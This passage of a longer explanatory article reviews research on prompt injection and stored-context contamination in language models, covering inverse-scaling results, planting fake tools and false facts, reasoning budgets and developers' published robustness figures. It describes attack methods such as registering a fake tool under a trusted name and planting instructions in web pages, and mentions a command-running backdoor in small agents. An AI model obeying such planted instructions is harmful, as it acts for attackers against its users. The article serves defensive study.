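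In some tasks, larger models were more likely to repeat memorised text instead of following instructions. When the prompt asked for a quote starting "Absence makes the heart grow" and ending in "heavy", they were more likely to choose the familiar "fonder". On other tasks, larger models reproduced common human errors in logic, overlooked the word "not", or inferred the wrong pattern from worked examples that were correct but misleading. None of these tasks involved an attacker, but someone who knew about the weaknesses could write prompts to exploit them.

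One winning task closely resembled prompt injection. The prompt instructed the model to repeat or capitalise some sentences and not to follow any instructions in them. After a few examples, it gave the model a sentence containing a command, such as "list the Seven Dwarves", to repeat or capitalise.

The smallest models did badly because they could not do the copying. Performance improved up to about 10^21 operations, then declined in every model family as models began to obey the embedded commands. Among large models, families with extra training to follow instructions or satisfy human raters did worst. The score was based on the probability a model gave to the right words, so part of the decline could be due to models becoming more confident in their wrong answers rather than giving more of them.

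*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports results on the same 11 tasks for PaLM, a family of Google models with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, rose steadily on one, and kept falling on four, including the one with embedded commands.

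Adding one solved example to the prompt produced a recovery on the embedded-command task too, although the largest model was still little or no better than the one with 1 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models are capable enough to attempt an easier, wrong task, such as completing a familiar quote, while the largest can ignore it. They did not test this explanation.

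Both sets of results come from models that are now several generations old, many of which had no post-training. They still show that a trend among smaller models can reverse at larger sizes, for better or worse. Some of the weaknesses have persisted. Otmakhova and colleagues found that a Llama model with 405 billion parameters still had trouble with negation. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Ren and colleagues in which models with more pretraining computation were less robust on jailbreak tests. Developers now directly measure how well models resist embedded commands.

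### Contamination through stored context

*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) has the widest comparison of model sizes for attacks through stored context, covering 20 models from ten families, with 1.5 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. Wang planted false facts, preferences, instructions or a persona in the material around a model, for example by registering a fake tool under a trusted tool's name. Wang then measured the contamination rate, the share of runs in which the planted content showed up in the model's behaviour.

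Every model was susceptible, with rates from 20% to 100% and a median of 70%. A Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters had the lowest rate, but a Llama model with 8 billion reached 100%, and Kimi K2, with 1 trillion, had a rate of 50%. Only seven of the models went through the same test procedure. Among those seven, a linear fit of rate to the logarithm of model size explained 25% of the variation, and the relationship was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.256).

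This result leaves the effect of size unresolved, as Wang acknowledges. With seven models, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The rates for individual models are also imprecise, because some models had only 20 runs, and a measured rate of 50% in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 70%. The choice of test also matters, since the Llama model that scored 100% in this comparison scored 50% in a separate test of defences.

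The same method of planting content contaminated 98.9% of security analyses but only 27.8% of code recommendations. When Wang switched off the mechanism in the surrounding software that links names to tools, contamination fell to zero in both models tested, though the result was partly inevitable because the change removed the attacker's way in.

Some kinds of contamination lasted longer than others. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, planted preferences and instructions still worked in all ten runs after ten more turns of conversation, while a planted style of signing off fell from nine runs to one. The model never accepted the claim that Lyon is the capital of France, but two Qwen coding models did keep planted falsehoods. The claim about Lyon contradicts what a model has learned about France, whereas an instruction to always recommend Python contradicts nothing it has learned. Greater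 knowledge may therefore protect a model against planted falsehoods but not against planted preferences.

Contamination also spread between agents, rising from 40% to 75% in a chain of four that passed work to one another. A check by a separate call to the model, without the contaminated context, cut contamination by 20% to 79% across eight models, with a median of 36.5%. A stricter outside check brought the rate down to 10% or less in seven of the eight. All the scenarios were artificial, so the rates are better for comparing conditions than for predicting how often real systems would fail.

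### Whether extra reasoning protects

Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer without adding parameters. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning helps models resist attacks, using OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. In one task, the models solved arithmetic problems while an attacker controlled a section of the prompt that they were told to ignore. In another, they looked up an answer on a web page that contained several planted instructions to output a particular word.

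With more reasoning, attacks succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero, even though the researchers had not trained the models against these attacks. In some settings, however, extra reasoning at first made attacks more successful, perhaps because the model needed a minimum amount of computation to follow the attacker's instructions. This is the same pattern as in the example with *c* and *r*, but with reasoning in place of size.

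Longer reasoning did not reliably help the model resist harmful requests. Attackers often found wording that left it unclear whether answering would break the rules, and more thinking does not settle an unclear rule. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can take more care in applying a law but cannot fix one that is badly written.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set a reasoning budget of 100 to 16,000 tokens. A model that reached the limit had to answer at once, and one that stopped early was prompted to continue. The table shows the approximate percentage of cases in which a model resisted. The first three rows are based only on the final answer, and the last only on the reasoning.

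| Attack | Model | Part judged | Resisted, 100 tokens | Resisted, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B | Answer | 35 | 75 |
| Extracting a secret from the prompt | QwQ-32B | Answer | 60 | 80 |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | Answer | 70 | 70 |
| Prompt injection | R1-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 90 | Under 20 |

The gains in the first two rows depended on clear rules, as did the gains for OpenAI's models. The prompts included an explicit rule against following other instructions in the data, and longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to identify and apply it.

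The last row shows the opposite trend, because every extra token of reasoning is another chance for unwanted text to appear. If each token has a 0.01% chance of revealing something harmful, the chance that at least one does is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. How much this matters depends on the attack. A password that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked, but a model that repeats an injected command in its reasoning may still ignore it in its answer.

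Hiding the reasoning does not fully solve the problem. Some models call tools while they reason, so a harmful action could happen before there is a final answer to check. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this in a small experiment. They also point out that attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal its hidden reasoning.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* hypothesizes that the benefit of reasoning varies so much because extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. It reports that reasoning helped most in models that were already robust, and that model size did not explain the results.

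### Prompt injection in current models

Developers now publish results from prompt-injection tests, and these vary greatly with the environment in which the model works. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

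The success rate over many attempts cannot be calculated directly from the rate for a single attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of working, the success rate would reach about 79% after eight attempts. The actual rate was no higher after 200 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

Later models did better on some tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that single attack attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time across 19 scenarios, compared with about 18% for Opus 4.6 and 14% for Sonnet 4.6. The security company Gray Swan ran this test with the UK's AI Security Institute. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. According to figures that the consultancy Digital Applied (2026)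 quotes from that system card, attacks that adapt to the model during coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8.

Newer models do not always do better, though, and whether they look safer can depend on the choice of test. On tests of coding and computer use, Mythos 5 did worse than one of its predecessors, scoring between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concludes that the new model and its safeguards were less effective at blocking injections, and criticises Anthropic for presenting the results too favourably.

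OpenAI's results also depend on how the attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when attackers typed instructions directly into a chat, but higher rates when the instructions came through tools and outside content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents the newer model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

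Developers seldom disclose the parameter counts of commercial models, so these comparisons cannot show what size contributed. Newer models also differ in their training, and developers often add separate filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards in Fable, so size cannot explain any difference in how easily they can be misused.

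### Success rates, channels and harm

In the earlier estimate of expected harm, greater harm per success could outweigh a lower success rate, and extra channels add to this effect. Suppose an older assistant reads only text that users paste in. Attackers make 1,000 attempts, 5% succeed, and each success does one unit of harm, for a total of 50. A newer assistant reads web pages, emails and files, and attackers make 1,000 attempts through each. Only 1% succeed, but each success does four units of harm because the assistant can also send messages and run programs. The total is 3 × 1,000 × 0.01 × 4 = 120, more than twice as much.

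These extra channels depend on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. Zhang and colleagues attribute prompt injection and malicious tools to the broader shift to connecting models to outside data and letting them act, and argue that older defences do not transfer well to these systems. Small models can also have tools and stored memory, and Hu and colleagues planted their command-running backdoor in agents with as few as 0.6 billion parameters. Greater ability makes such connections more useful, so people have a reason to add them.

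The owner of a capable model can still limit the damage. If the newer assistant in the example could read the same three sources but not send messages or run programs, each successful attack might do only one unit of harm. The total harm would then be 30 units, less than for the older assistant.
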